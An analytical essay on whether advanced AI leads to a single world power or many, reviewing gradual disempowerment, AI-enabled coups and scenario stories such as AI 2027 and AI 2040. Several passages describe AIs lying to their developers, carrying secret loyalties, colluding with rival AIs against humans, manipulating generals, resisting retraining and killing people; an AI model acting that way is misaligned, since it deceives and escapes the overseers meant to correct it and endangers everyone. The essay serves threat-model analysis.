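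In one story, software takes over the work of managers. Automated companies negotiate and build faster than companies that wait for people to make decisions, and they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they can mine, manufacture and generate power without outside help. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

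Christiano objected that this sounds like ordinary misalignment. He asked why each company's AI, if it really works for the shareholders, does not warn them, and why they do not receive what it produces. Critch replied that the boards would have told their AIs to stop checking in with them because checking in was slow. Each board would want the others to stop running their AIs this way, but the boards would fail to agree, partly because competition law can forbid such deals. Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while leading them to their deaths is a central example of misalignment.

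They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano imagined an investor who saves 95 per cent of their income in a world that saves 99 per cent on average. He estimated that the investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, which would still leave the investor about 5,000 times richer. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the share would fall by only about a third.) Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but thought that agents interested only in power might win the early competition, before anyone had agreed on rules.

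Shulman thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about two-fifths of world output, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. There would be few enough leading powers to bargain with each other. He acknowledged that this might change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

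One participant suggested that leaders might trust AIs that were loyal but bad at bargaining. The AIs could make automatic threats, each expecting the other side to back down, and start a war too fast for people to stop. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would give such incompetent systems irreversible control of nuclear weapons. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race between cultures to loosen their control of AI would cause extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that one power would take over the world. These are one person's estimates, but they show how someone very worried about AI could think a singleton is the smaller danger.

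Shulman's reply is convincing when the danger is obvious and deadly, but less so when people lose influence slowly and live comfortably for most of the process, the possibility Kulveit and colleagues examine.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People can vote, strike or choose what to buy, but their labour also gives them influence without any deliberate effort. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

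Oil-rich states provide a partial test, because a government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens and usually has less need to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect income from AI to have a similar effect. AI police and soldiers would remove another of a government's reasons to keep the public's support.

The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people dependent on the state just as the state was ceasing to need them. If companies also used their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, the state might become less willing to keep paying. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are rich but have little say over the future, from a severe one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Either could happen even if every AI did what its immediate user asked.

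*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose power. That is a large assumption, because mass unemployment might lead to strikes, bans or a change of government long before AI could run the police. But if one country stopped developing AI, its rivals might continue, and fear of falling behind could persuade it to start again.

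Competition between powers is therefore part of the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. A singleton could remove the competition by deciding how fast to automate, but it could not so easily restore people's bargaining power. A world government with no rivals and no need for workers would have even less reason than an oil state to listen to its citizens, unless its constitution and AIs required it to.

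### A small group with an obedient army

The people at the top might also take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could do this with AI. Forethought summarises three dangers:

- A leader could make AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to an institution such as parliament or the courts.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people use and trust.
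- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

All three matter because a coup currently needs help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak the plan, and engineers can stop work. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff his security forces. If AIs did these jobs, a president or a chief executive might need only a handful of accomplices.

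Better alignment would not prevent an AI-assisted coup, and could make one easier, because an AI that perfectly obeys one person would be useful to a dictator. The remedy is to make AIs obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to test whether they do. Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and using security strong enough to restrain a company's own senior executives.

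An attempted coup could also turn into an AI takeover. One commenter on the analysis pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AIs with the use of force and could not easily have other people supervise them. If the AIs had goals of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take power themselves.

Having several powers would limit how far a coup could spread, but would not stop one from happening. Suppose each of five powers has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling to a coup. The chance that at least one will fall is 41 per cent, but the chance that all five will is only one in 100,000. A singleton with the same 10 per cent risk would make a tyranny somewhere much less likely, but any tyranny would cover the world. If all five powers used an AI with the same secret loyalty, they would be about as vulnerable as the singleton.

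Foreign powers can shelter refugees, publish what a dictator censors and deter him from invading, but they usually cannot remove him if he has nuclear weapons. Some of this protection depends on people being useful. A country that wants engineers has a selfish reason to take in people who flee a dictatorship. Once AIs do all the engineering, it may have little selfish reason to admit them, and they would have to rely on its goodwill.

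Forethought warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs its people's labour, so it would be dangerous for any single country to dominate. But it wants the leading project to be far enough ahead to slow down when AI development becomes most dangerous. It suggests three ways to partly address both concerns: a single leading country that divides power among several companies and guards against takeovers, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a fully global project.

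These arrangements would protect people only if the members kept some power. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have some now because the chip industry depends on what they supply, and Forethought suggests that allies of the United States could gain more by building their own datacentres and chip plants. That influence would be greatest early on, while new plants were slow to build. If the lead country learned to make everything itself, its partners would need another way to hold it to the agreement, which they would have to secure beforehand.

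## How published AI scenarios end

Some forecasters write year-by-year stories about the future, with named companies and dated events. They have to decide how many powers there will be, because the plot must show rivals fighting, merging or carrying on side by side. Most of the stories below end with a single power, though they begin in something like today's world, where nine countries have nuclear weapons and several companies are trying to build AGI.

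### Two AIs agree on a successor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. China brings its best AI researchers into a collective under another fictional company, DeepCent, and steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. By September 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's research now depends on its newest model, Agent-4, and its safety team has found signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

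In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the sole goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, but the American president sees no reason to stop while he is winning. In 2028, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. Hardly anyone except DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both armies give their AIs more control.

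In 2029 the American and Chinese governments agree to end the arms race. They replace their two AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. Its actual goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

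In this scenario, the number of powers falls to one in 2029, months before anyone dies, and hardly anybody notices. Presidents and ministers keep their jobs but no longer hold real power. There are probably about as many governments in early 2030 as there were in 2025.

### A deal behind China's back

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers establish that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down, and build less capable models whose reasoning they can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

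An enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, now controls the project. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. As a precaution, every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AIs.

OpenBrain has about five times DeepCent's computing power and slowly pulls ahead. In February 2028 its AI speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. At those rates, the Americans make as much progress each month as human researchers without AI would make in nearly 17 years, and the Chinese make 12.5 years' worth.

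That summer, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to let the Americans examine it. They agree to run tests using their own older models, and DeepCent-2 passes. A month later it secretly offers to betray the Chinese government, telling OpenBrain's superintelligence, Safer-4, that it does not care about China and wants resources for its own research.

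Safer-4, which is aligned with the Americans who control it, accepts a deal with DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 gets a minority share of the resources in space, while Safer-4 gets the rest and is largely free to act as it chooses on Earth. To enforce the deal, the two AIs design another Consensus-1 and chips that can run only that system. Both governments install these under a public treaty that appears to give each of them most of what it wants. Around 2030, the Chinese government tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, and its own AI systems sabotage the attempt. A bloodless coup leads to elections. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

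The AI Futures Project, which published the story, calls this a takeover by the committee. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe AI 2027 as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. But Consensus-1 would uphold the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it, so even the committee could not take back DeepCent-2's share of space. The arrangement resembles Bostrom's idea of a singleton made of self-enforcing norms, with the committee ruling within the treaty's limits.

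In both endings, the American AI bargains with the Chinese one instead of conquering it. The AIs succeed where the governments fail because they can build an enforcer that they both trust. Matolcsi counts the trick on China as a kind of war, and expects a real race to end in a more obvious one. The trick requires a lot of trust from the Chinese leaders, who have to replace their chips with hardware that a rival's AI helped to design, on the advice of an AI they have already been told is disloyal.

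### A treaty until 2040

The same group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if they had done nothing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group reasons that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Hamamoto (2026) retells the plot year by year in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it got superintelligence first. Owners of large datacentres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing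 power, and most other countries have joined them in a body called the Consortium.

Development restarts in 2030 under common rules. Developers publish almost all their research, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The Consortium prefers progress through bigger datacentres over better algorithms, because people can switch off a datacentre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the Consortium pauses development again to work on alignment.

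Scott Alexander, who helped to write both stories, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal would keep the two countries level. A ceiling on AI capabilities rises for both at the same time. Alexander estimates that a cheating country could hide 1.5 per cent of chips, and would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them. Unequal growth could also upset the balance. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore restrict AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor.

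To back up the inspections, each country builds its new datacentres within reach of the other's army, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would try to seize the Chinese datacentres, and China would destroy them rather than lose them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Whoever broke the deal would lose a lot of computing power, but few people would have to die.

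The world stays multipolar for eleven years. In 2040, governments hand what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" to AIs they have come to trust. Presidents still decide ordinary policy, but the AIs control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. People can no longer shut the AIs down. AI development then proceeds carefully to superintelligence, and in the epilogue humanity divides up the galaxies.

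Alexander expects countries to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to settle any conflicts by bargaining. It is unclear how many powers this would leave. There would still be several if each country's AIs could abandon the bargain and use that country's missiles, but only one if the AIs had bound themselves to common rules that none of them could break.

The deal might also fail before 2040. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell each other, and to keep Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones at all times. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret.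 Plan A tries to slow such discoveries, but if one happened anyway, inspectors could no longer tell who had superintelligence by checking large datacentres.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought the American government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them privately owned while it negotiated with China. A takeover would change who controls American AI but not the number of top-level powers, because the companies in the story already obey their governments.

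### What happens to the other missiles?

Matolcsi reads Plan A as ending in a monopoly of force, and complains that Plan A skips the step that produces it. For most of the story, countries keep missiles pointed at one another, but by the end nobody seems to worry that a Russian president might go mad and launch his country's missiles. The plan mentions compensating nuclear powers for their cooperation, and Russia gets a share of the benefits, but Matolcsi doubts that all nine nuclear powers would accept. He also expects the new technology to let small countries build terrible weapons.

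Matolcsi expects the Consortium to use force against countries that refuse to disarm, perhaps by sending bee-sized drones to cut the wires of their nuclear weapons. It could instead try to defend its members against those countries, but he doubts voters would accept what that requires. When he asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligences would protect people from engineered diseases, the researcher suggested large, comfortable bunkers, and then nanobots injected into everyone. Matolcsi thinks that if voters heard they needed injections because of a bioweapons programme in Eritrea, they would ask why nobody could stop the programme instead.

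One commenter replied that the defences need not include injections, since nanobots in the environment and ultraviolet light might be enough. That could make the defences more popular, but the holdouts would still be armed. Matolcsi's criticism seems right, because disarming a nuclear state against its will is among the hardest steps in any route to a singleton. If even one holdout kept missiles that could get through, the world would still be multipolar, with the Consortium by far the strongest power.

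### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors also sketch other ways the United States might respond in 2029, and Hamamoto reports their estimates. The odds that each plan happens are ranges of estimates from five of the authors. The last column gives the view of one of them, Eli Lifland, who says he is not at all confident in the exact figures.

| Plan | American policy | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
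| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Agree a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotage China's AI projects and spend the extra time on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C | Let the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Race at close to full speed | 25–50% | 25% |
| S | Halt progress at the frontier for at least a few years | No separate figure | No estimate |

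A variant of Plan C that adds domestic regulation gets 8–25 per cent and 45 per cent. By these estimates, the recommended plan is less likely than an outright race, and Lifland would put the chance of a misaligned takeover above a quarter even if the United States attempted the plan.

In Plan B, the president merges the main American AI companies into one project under his control and offers frontier AI to any nation that joins his coalition. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is keeping its own promises, and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks on China lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

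Plan C also fails over verification, because the Americans will not admit Chinese inspectors. Britain, France, India, Japan and other middle powers push for a deal that would let them build frontier AI themselves, but do not get one. The leading American company pauses briefly, its competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend a fifth of their computing power on safety and still outpace China. From there the story follows AI 2027's slowdown ending. Plan D is closest to AI 2027's race ending.

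Plan S leaves today's states in place, at least at first. One author told a reader that it might even be better than Plan A. When another reader asked why the plan did not include raising human intelligence, an author replied that smarter people might just build superintelligence faster. The same author admitted leaving the short stories for Plans S and B without a definite outcome.

| Story | Main rivals | What changes the number of powers | Who rules at the end |
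| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027, race ending | The US and China, then their AIs | Both AIs give way to a common successor in 2029 | Consensus-1, a misaligned AI |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending (also Plan C) | The US and China | The AIs make a secret deal in 2028, and a coup follows in China around 2030 | An American committee, within the limits of the AIs' treaty |
| AI 2040, Plan A | The US and China | Governments hand their armed forces to AIs in 2040 | Aligned AIs, with people deciding ordinary policy |
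| AI 2040, Plan B | An American coalition and China | The president must choose between war and a handover to AIs | Left open |
| AI 2040, Plan S | Today's states | The halt itself changes nothing | Left open |

Other scenarios end similarly. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a misaligned AI escapes its developer's control and takes over. So does Sable, the AI in a story from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). But several powers survive in *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, by the blogger L Rudolf L. A long, detailed story can therefore stay multipolar, though few authors have written one.

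### Why so many end with one power

How a scenario ends depends a good deal on what its writers believe. The AI Futures Project thinks that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the race must therefore end in war, a deal or something close to surrender. Writers who believe this are unlikely to produce a scenario in which rivals coexist for centuries.

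Fast progress alone would not produce the endings of AI 2027, where the Chinese AI is never far behind and nobody defeats it. Those endings also require AIs that can make an agreement binding. Without the jointly designed successor, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would be two heavily armed powers that distrusted each other, much like the superpowers of the Cold War. A reader who doubts that AIs could verify each other's designs should expect multipolar endings to be more likely than AI 2027 suggests, even if progress is just as fast.

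Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they wrote the race ending of AI 2027 by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, without trying to reach any particular ending. They discarded many drafts. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards and, according to the AI Futures Project, based it on what would most likely keep humans in control, so they had partly chosen its outcome in advance.

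Alexander says more frankly that the AIs in Plan A start an intelligence explosion soon after the 2040 handover only for "narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe. The date a story ends can decide how many powers it ends with. If Plan A had stopped in 2039, or AI 2027 at the end of 2027, America and China would both still have been powers. Plans B and S, which got much less space, stop before anything is settled.

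Writing about many actors at once is also hard. With two powers, a writer has one relationship to keep track of, but nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and any pair might ally or fight. In AI 2027, one company stands for most of the American AI industry and another for all of China's. AI 2027 covers the Middle East, Africa and South America in a single sentence about their disappearing influence.

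Plan A includes more countries, but Alexander describes the others as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and Hamamoto found only one mention of Japan in its 90 pages. By 2035 an American adult receives about $1 million a year from fees on computing power and robots, while people elsewhere average $9,000. Plan A calls this an unfair concession to political reality. A real Russia or India might refuse such terms. This kind of simplification is probably the main reason for the gap that Matolcsi found, since the countries most likely to keep the world multipolar have only minor roles in the scenarios.

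We can't estimate the chance of a singleton by counting how these stories end. One small group wrote most of them, and dramatic stories attract more readers than uneventful ones. Detail also makes any particular story unlikely, whether it ends with one power or many. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true.

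The AI Futures Project explored many other branches while writing AI 2027, and it invites readers to write their own from wherever they think the story first goes wrong. Writing alternatives is a better use of the scenario than treating it as a data point. The plot was detailed enough for Matolcsi to notice that Russia's missiles were missing and ask what had happened to them.

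## Is the number of powers the right first question?

Someone could agree that a singleton is likely and still think the number of powers is a poor first way to sort futures. A sceptic would argue that it groups very different worlds together and separates similar ones. A democratic world republic and an AI that has killed everybody both count as singletons, while two peaceful and prosperous worlds fall into different categories because one has a world government and the other has an effective treaty. If survival and freedom vary more within the categories than between them, we learn little about either by counting powers.

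We can judge polarity, or any proposed replacement, by whether people can classify outcomes consistently and whether the answer predicts what matters, is independent of other variables, and stays fixed over time.

### One story, several classifications

In one story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear states jointly build a single superintelligence. Whether this world counts as singleton or multipolar depends on whose definition we use.

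| Whose definition | What it asks | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Does one nation have a DSA? | Multipolar |
| Matolcsi | Does anyone have a worldwide monopoly of force? | Unipolar, if the superintelligence enforces the deal |
| Bostrom | Can one agency at the top prevent all threats and control its domain? | Arguably a singleton |

Matolcsi does not discuss this story, but he counts a peacefully formed coalition as unipolar if it has a monopoly of force. The superintelligence could take instructions from several governments and still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but the arrangement would fail Matolcsi's test if one of those governments could withdraw and defend itself. The EA Forum's entry on singletons uses an even looser definition, which requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

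The post's other multipolar stories have the same problem. They end with a joint project, a treaty that AIs enforce, or a winner that uses its superintelligence to give everyone a roughly equal say in the future, and all of these could arguably be singletons by Bostrom's definition. If they were counted that way, the post's probabilities would change from 17 per cent unipolar and 25 per cent multipolar to 42 per cent and zero, with no change in the events being forecast.

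*AI 2040* is also hard to classify. Matolcsi reads it as ending in a monopoly of force. But in the AI Futures Project's story, a dangerous way of training AI is banned everywhere when a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. One critic complains that this "deal" only helps countries use force with better information. If the critic is right, several powers remain. But if the United States and China would have to obey even when they lost the vote, the voting system starts to look like the supreme agency.

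One forum commenter took this to its extreme, arguing that if rational agents could negotiate perfectly and bind themselves to the results, they would act as a single agent while remaining equal and autonomous. The commenter thought we could call that world either unipolar or completely multilateral.

Most of these disputes would go away if everyone asked what would happen when a member refused to cooperate. A member counts as a separate power if it could refuse and stay independent, and otherwise as part of something larger. This rule is clear enough but hard to apply, because it requires knowing who would win a conflict that may never happen.

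### What polarity predicts

Suppose humanity's chance of surviving with a real say in its future is as follows. The numbers are invented, and "aligned" means that the most powerful AIs mostly share human values.

| | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One power | 80% | 0% |
| Many powers | 70% | 20% |

If all four cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 42.5 per cent. It is 40 per cent if there will be one power and 45 per cent if there will be many. Alignment makes a larger difference, since the chance is 75 per cent if AI will be aligned and 10 per cent if it will be misaligned. A forecaster who could ask only one question would therefore learn more by asking about alignment than about the number of powers.

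Polarity matters more in this example than those small changes suggest. With aligned AI, one power is better by 10 percentage points, and with misaligned AI, many powers are better by 20. These opposite effects mostly cancel out for someone who knows only the number of powers. Polarity is therefore a useful second question here, after whether the AI is aligned.

The result changes if the number of powers affects alignment. Suppose a lone leader can slow down and has a 70 per cent chance of aligning its AI, while rivals in a race have a 30 per cent chance. The chance of a good outcome is 56 per cent with one power and 35 per cent with many. Every number in the table is the same as before, but polarity is now a much better predictor because it is also evidence about alignment. If having many powers made alignment easier instead, as Millidge's argument about trial and error suggests, that evidence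 would point the other way.

How well polarity predicts an outcome also depends on the outcome. A war between great powers needs at least two of them, so polarity is an excellent guide to whether such a war is possible. It is a much worse guide to whether people will be free. As one commenter pointed out, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has several superpowers, and people aren't free in any of them.

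Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security separately, rather than giving a single verdict on the number of projects. Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, but the United States might then go faster or slower in its race with China, and China might speed up in response. The number of Western projects is therefore not enough to tell whether the overall race would get better or worse.

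*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* in effect sorts outcomes first by whether people are still in control, and then by the number of powers, so the number of nations matters only in the 42 per cent of cases without a catastrophe.

This makes "Who controls the AI?" a serious candidate for the first question. Knowing the answer would help predict a great deal, but the many possible answers include voters, shareholders, a dictator and the AI itself, and people can control different parts of the same system. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a forum post, complains that people discuss concentration without saying what they mean, and separates who develops AI, who provides it as a service, and who decides what it does. A few firms might develop nearly all AI while millions of users direct it towards different goals. According to the post, this would make it less likely that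 all AIs would act as one misaligned agent. That is reasonable if the users really have control, but a developer that had built a secret loyalty into its model could override all of them at once.

### Causes and dates

A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists four features of an AI takeoff: how fast AI improves, whether it improves smoothly or in jumps, how similar AI systems are, and how concentrated power is among them. These features are distinct, but knowing one can change how likely another is. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, and that one power emerges in 80 per cent of fast takeoffs and 30 per cent of slow ones. The overall chance of a single power is then 45 per cent, and learning that the takeoff is fast raises it to 80 per cent.

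Speed might therefore make a better first question. People would notice a fast takeoff while it was happening, probably before anyone knew who had won, and the takeoff's speed would limit how much time they had to test AIs or negotiate. But the post on concentration quotes Richard Ngo as preferring to replace the usual division into fast and slow takeoffs with a spectrum from takeoffs within one organisation to takeoffs spread across many organisations and countries. We could also infer little from speed about the world a century later.

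As the main division between scenarios, the number of powers is supposed to shape the other distinctions, but it also depends on them. How fast AI improves, how easily secrets leak, and whether attack is easier than defence all help determine how many powers survive. The number of powers then affects some of these factors in turn, because a singleton could slow AI development, while several competing powers might not be able to.

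Either arrangement may also be temporary. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* therefore classifies scenarios by their state at the end of the century, but a scheme with a different date might classify the same history differently. One commenter expects that some unified authority will have to prevent disasters over the next decade, while attack is easy, but that several powers could safely share the world after about 50 years if defences improve. If the commenter is right, the number of powers will go from many to one and back to many.

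Counting only the final state would not solve this. Guive Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government could last a million years and still rule for only a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that part is 0.1 per cent. Yet a short period can matter more than a long one, because whoever has power during the first unstable years may set the rules that everyone lives under afterwards.

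### Choice or competition

Assadi's paper offers the main alternative to dividing future scenarios by polarity. He asks whether humanity will choose its future or get an evolutionary future, shaped by competition into something almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to outnumber hunter-gatherers and defeat them in fights over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it for humanity.

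Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that help people compete but make the world worse.

The second is strong coordination among several actors. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They enforced the rules themselves. Suppose a fisher who cheats gains $5 today but loses $4 on every later day because the others stop cooperating. Cheating pays only if he expects to fish there for at most one day after today. A commenter on another post argued that AGI could weaken this kind of cooperation, because a group whose AIs do all its work may no longer need to deal with its neighbours.

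States might strengthen their promises by depositing large sums they would lose if they cheated, or by building robots together to enforce a treaty. Assadi warns that one side could sabotage such a robot. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that seemed to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

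The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing its future to them. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there faced no competition from farmers. In the future, people might compete hard for a while, reach a place that nobody could conquer, and then live as they liked. But they would have to care enough about the distant future to make sacrifices for it.

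If none of these conditions holds, Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent an evolutionary future. Its probability is therefore at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This is a minimum because people may not use the chance they have. A world government makes it possible to choose the future, but its leaders might not bother or might not understand the consequences of their choices. The formula also assumes that humanity avoids extinction and an AI takeover first. Suppose that the three probabilities are 60, 50 and 50 per cent. The possibilities are then as follows:

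| What could prevent an evolutionary future | How many powers | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World government | One | 40% |
| Strong coordination | Several | 30% |
| Strong defensive advantage | Several | 15% |
| Nothing | Several | 15% |

Humanity has a chance to choose its future in 85 per cent of cases, and several powers exist in more than half of those. Sorting scenarios by the number of powers first would group these hopeful worlds with the 15 per cent of cases where competition decides everything. To lower that 15 per cent to below 1 per cent, someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. The figure would be that low if, for example, all three probabilities in the formula were about 21 per cent.

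The two schemes also suggest different policies. For someone who thinks only a singleton can stop harmful competition, the only remedy is to create one, which increases the risk of global tyranny. Assadi thinks promoting cooperation between states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

His categories also have unclear borders. Assadi is not sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation gave the central government very little power. A worldwide confederation of that kind could count as a world government or as strong coordination. If we counted all the cases of strong coordination as a single power, the chance of that outcome would rise from 40 to 70 per cent.

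### Who does the steering?

In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas ask a similar question about a much longer stretch of history. They describe physics, biological evolution and most cultural change as blind forces because none of them can look ahead. People can look ahead, but so far they are good at steering only small and medium-sized things. They can build a railway or vaccinate a population, but nobody chose the arms race, and many people who buy meat dislike the factory farms their purchases help create.

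Cotton-Barratt and Douglas define the choice transition as the point at which deliberate steering gains lasting influence over which new forces emerge. They expect it to happen if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition understands how new forces arise and can shape them, cares significantly about the long term, and coordinates well enough to carry out its plans. They think such a transition is very likely at some point, perhaps soon after AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world.

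One power could do the steering, but so could a coalition of very different AIs or a broad group of people with superintelligent assistants. The members could keep their competing preferences and make most decisions separately, as long as they could act together before a harmful new force took over. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect this to be harder than steering by a central power, because the members would have to agree with each other and anticipate the effects of their own rivalry. But a singleton might have no preferences about the long term, and could gradually give up control.

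Choice does not clearly do better than polarity on the four tests. Assadi counts a compromise as chosen if it falls within the range that the dominant actors could have agreed on. To apply this definition, we would have to know what they would have accepted if they had been able to bargain, which is at least as hard as knowing who would win a war. Choice is also a poor guide to whether the future is good. A dictator could choose a future that is horrible for everyone else, and competition sometimes produces things people like.

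It is also not obvious that a chosen future would stay chosen. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the transition would probably never reverse. But a commenter on their essay argued that steering would have to control all competition forever, even within the minds that do the steering. Learning often works by trying many things and keeping what succeeds, so some selection may be impossible to avoid. The commenter thought permanent control would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible.

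Dividing scenarios by choice does have one clear advantage, which is that it directly addresses whether anybody can stop a process that nobody wants. Polarity settles that question only if a single power is the only thing that could stop the process.

### Why one power seems natural

Ngo suggests that people find centralised solutions easier to imagine, which is also an objection to starting with polarity. It is much easier to picture a ministry feeding a city than the thousands of farms, lorries and shops that feed most cities without one.

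Millidge argues in *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) that the advantages of centralisation are usually obvious, such as better coordination and the ability to put more resources into one goal. The advantages of decentralisation take more thought to see. Local people know things that the centre doesn't, mistakes can be corrected in many places, and a single flaw is less likely to ruin everything. Forecasters who list only the advantages that first come to mind will therefore probably favour centralisation.

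*ai centralization and the one ring*, a LessWrong post, shows how the intuition can mislead. It argues that AI will beat people in every field as thoroughly as chess computers beat human champions, and that it would not be "natural" for several centres of power to stay roughly equal as they approach superintelligence. The chess example supports the first claim much better than the second, because many different programs can now beat every human champion. Castor, in the constellation Gemini, has six stars that orbit as three close pairs, although another writer argued that no solar system has five suns orbiting each other.

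None of this makes a singleton unlikely. An outcome that is easy to imagine can still happen, and the arguments about fast growth and first strikes do not depend on how easy it is to imagine. But Ngo's suggestion is a reason to ask for those arguments when someone calls a single winner natural.

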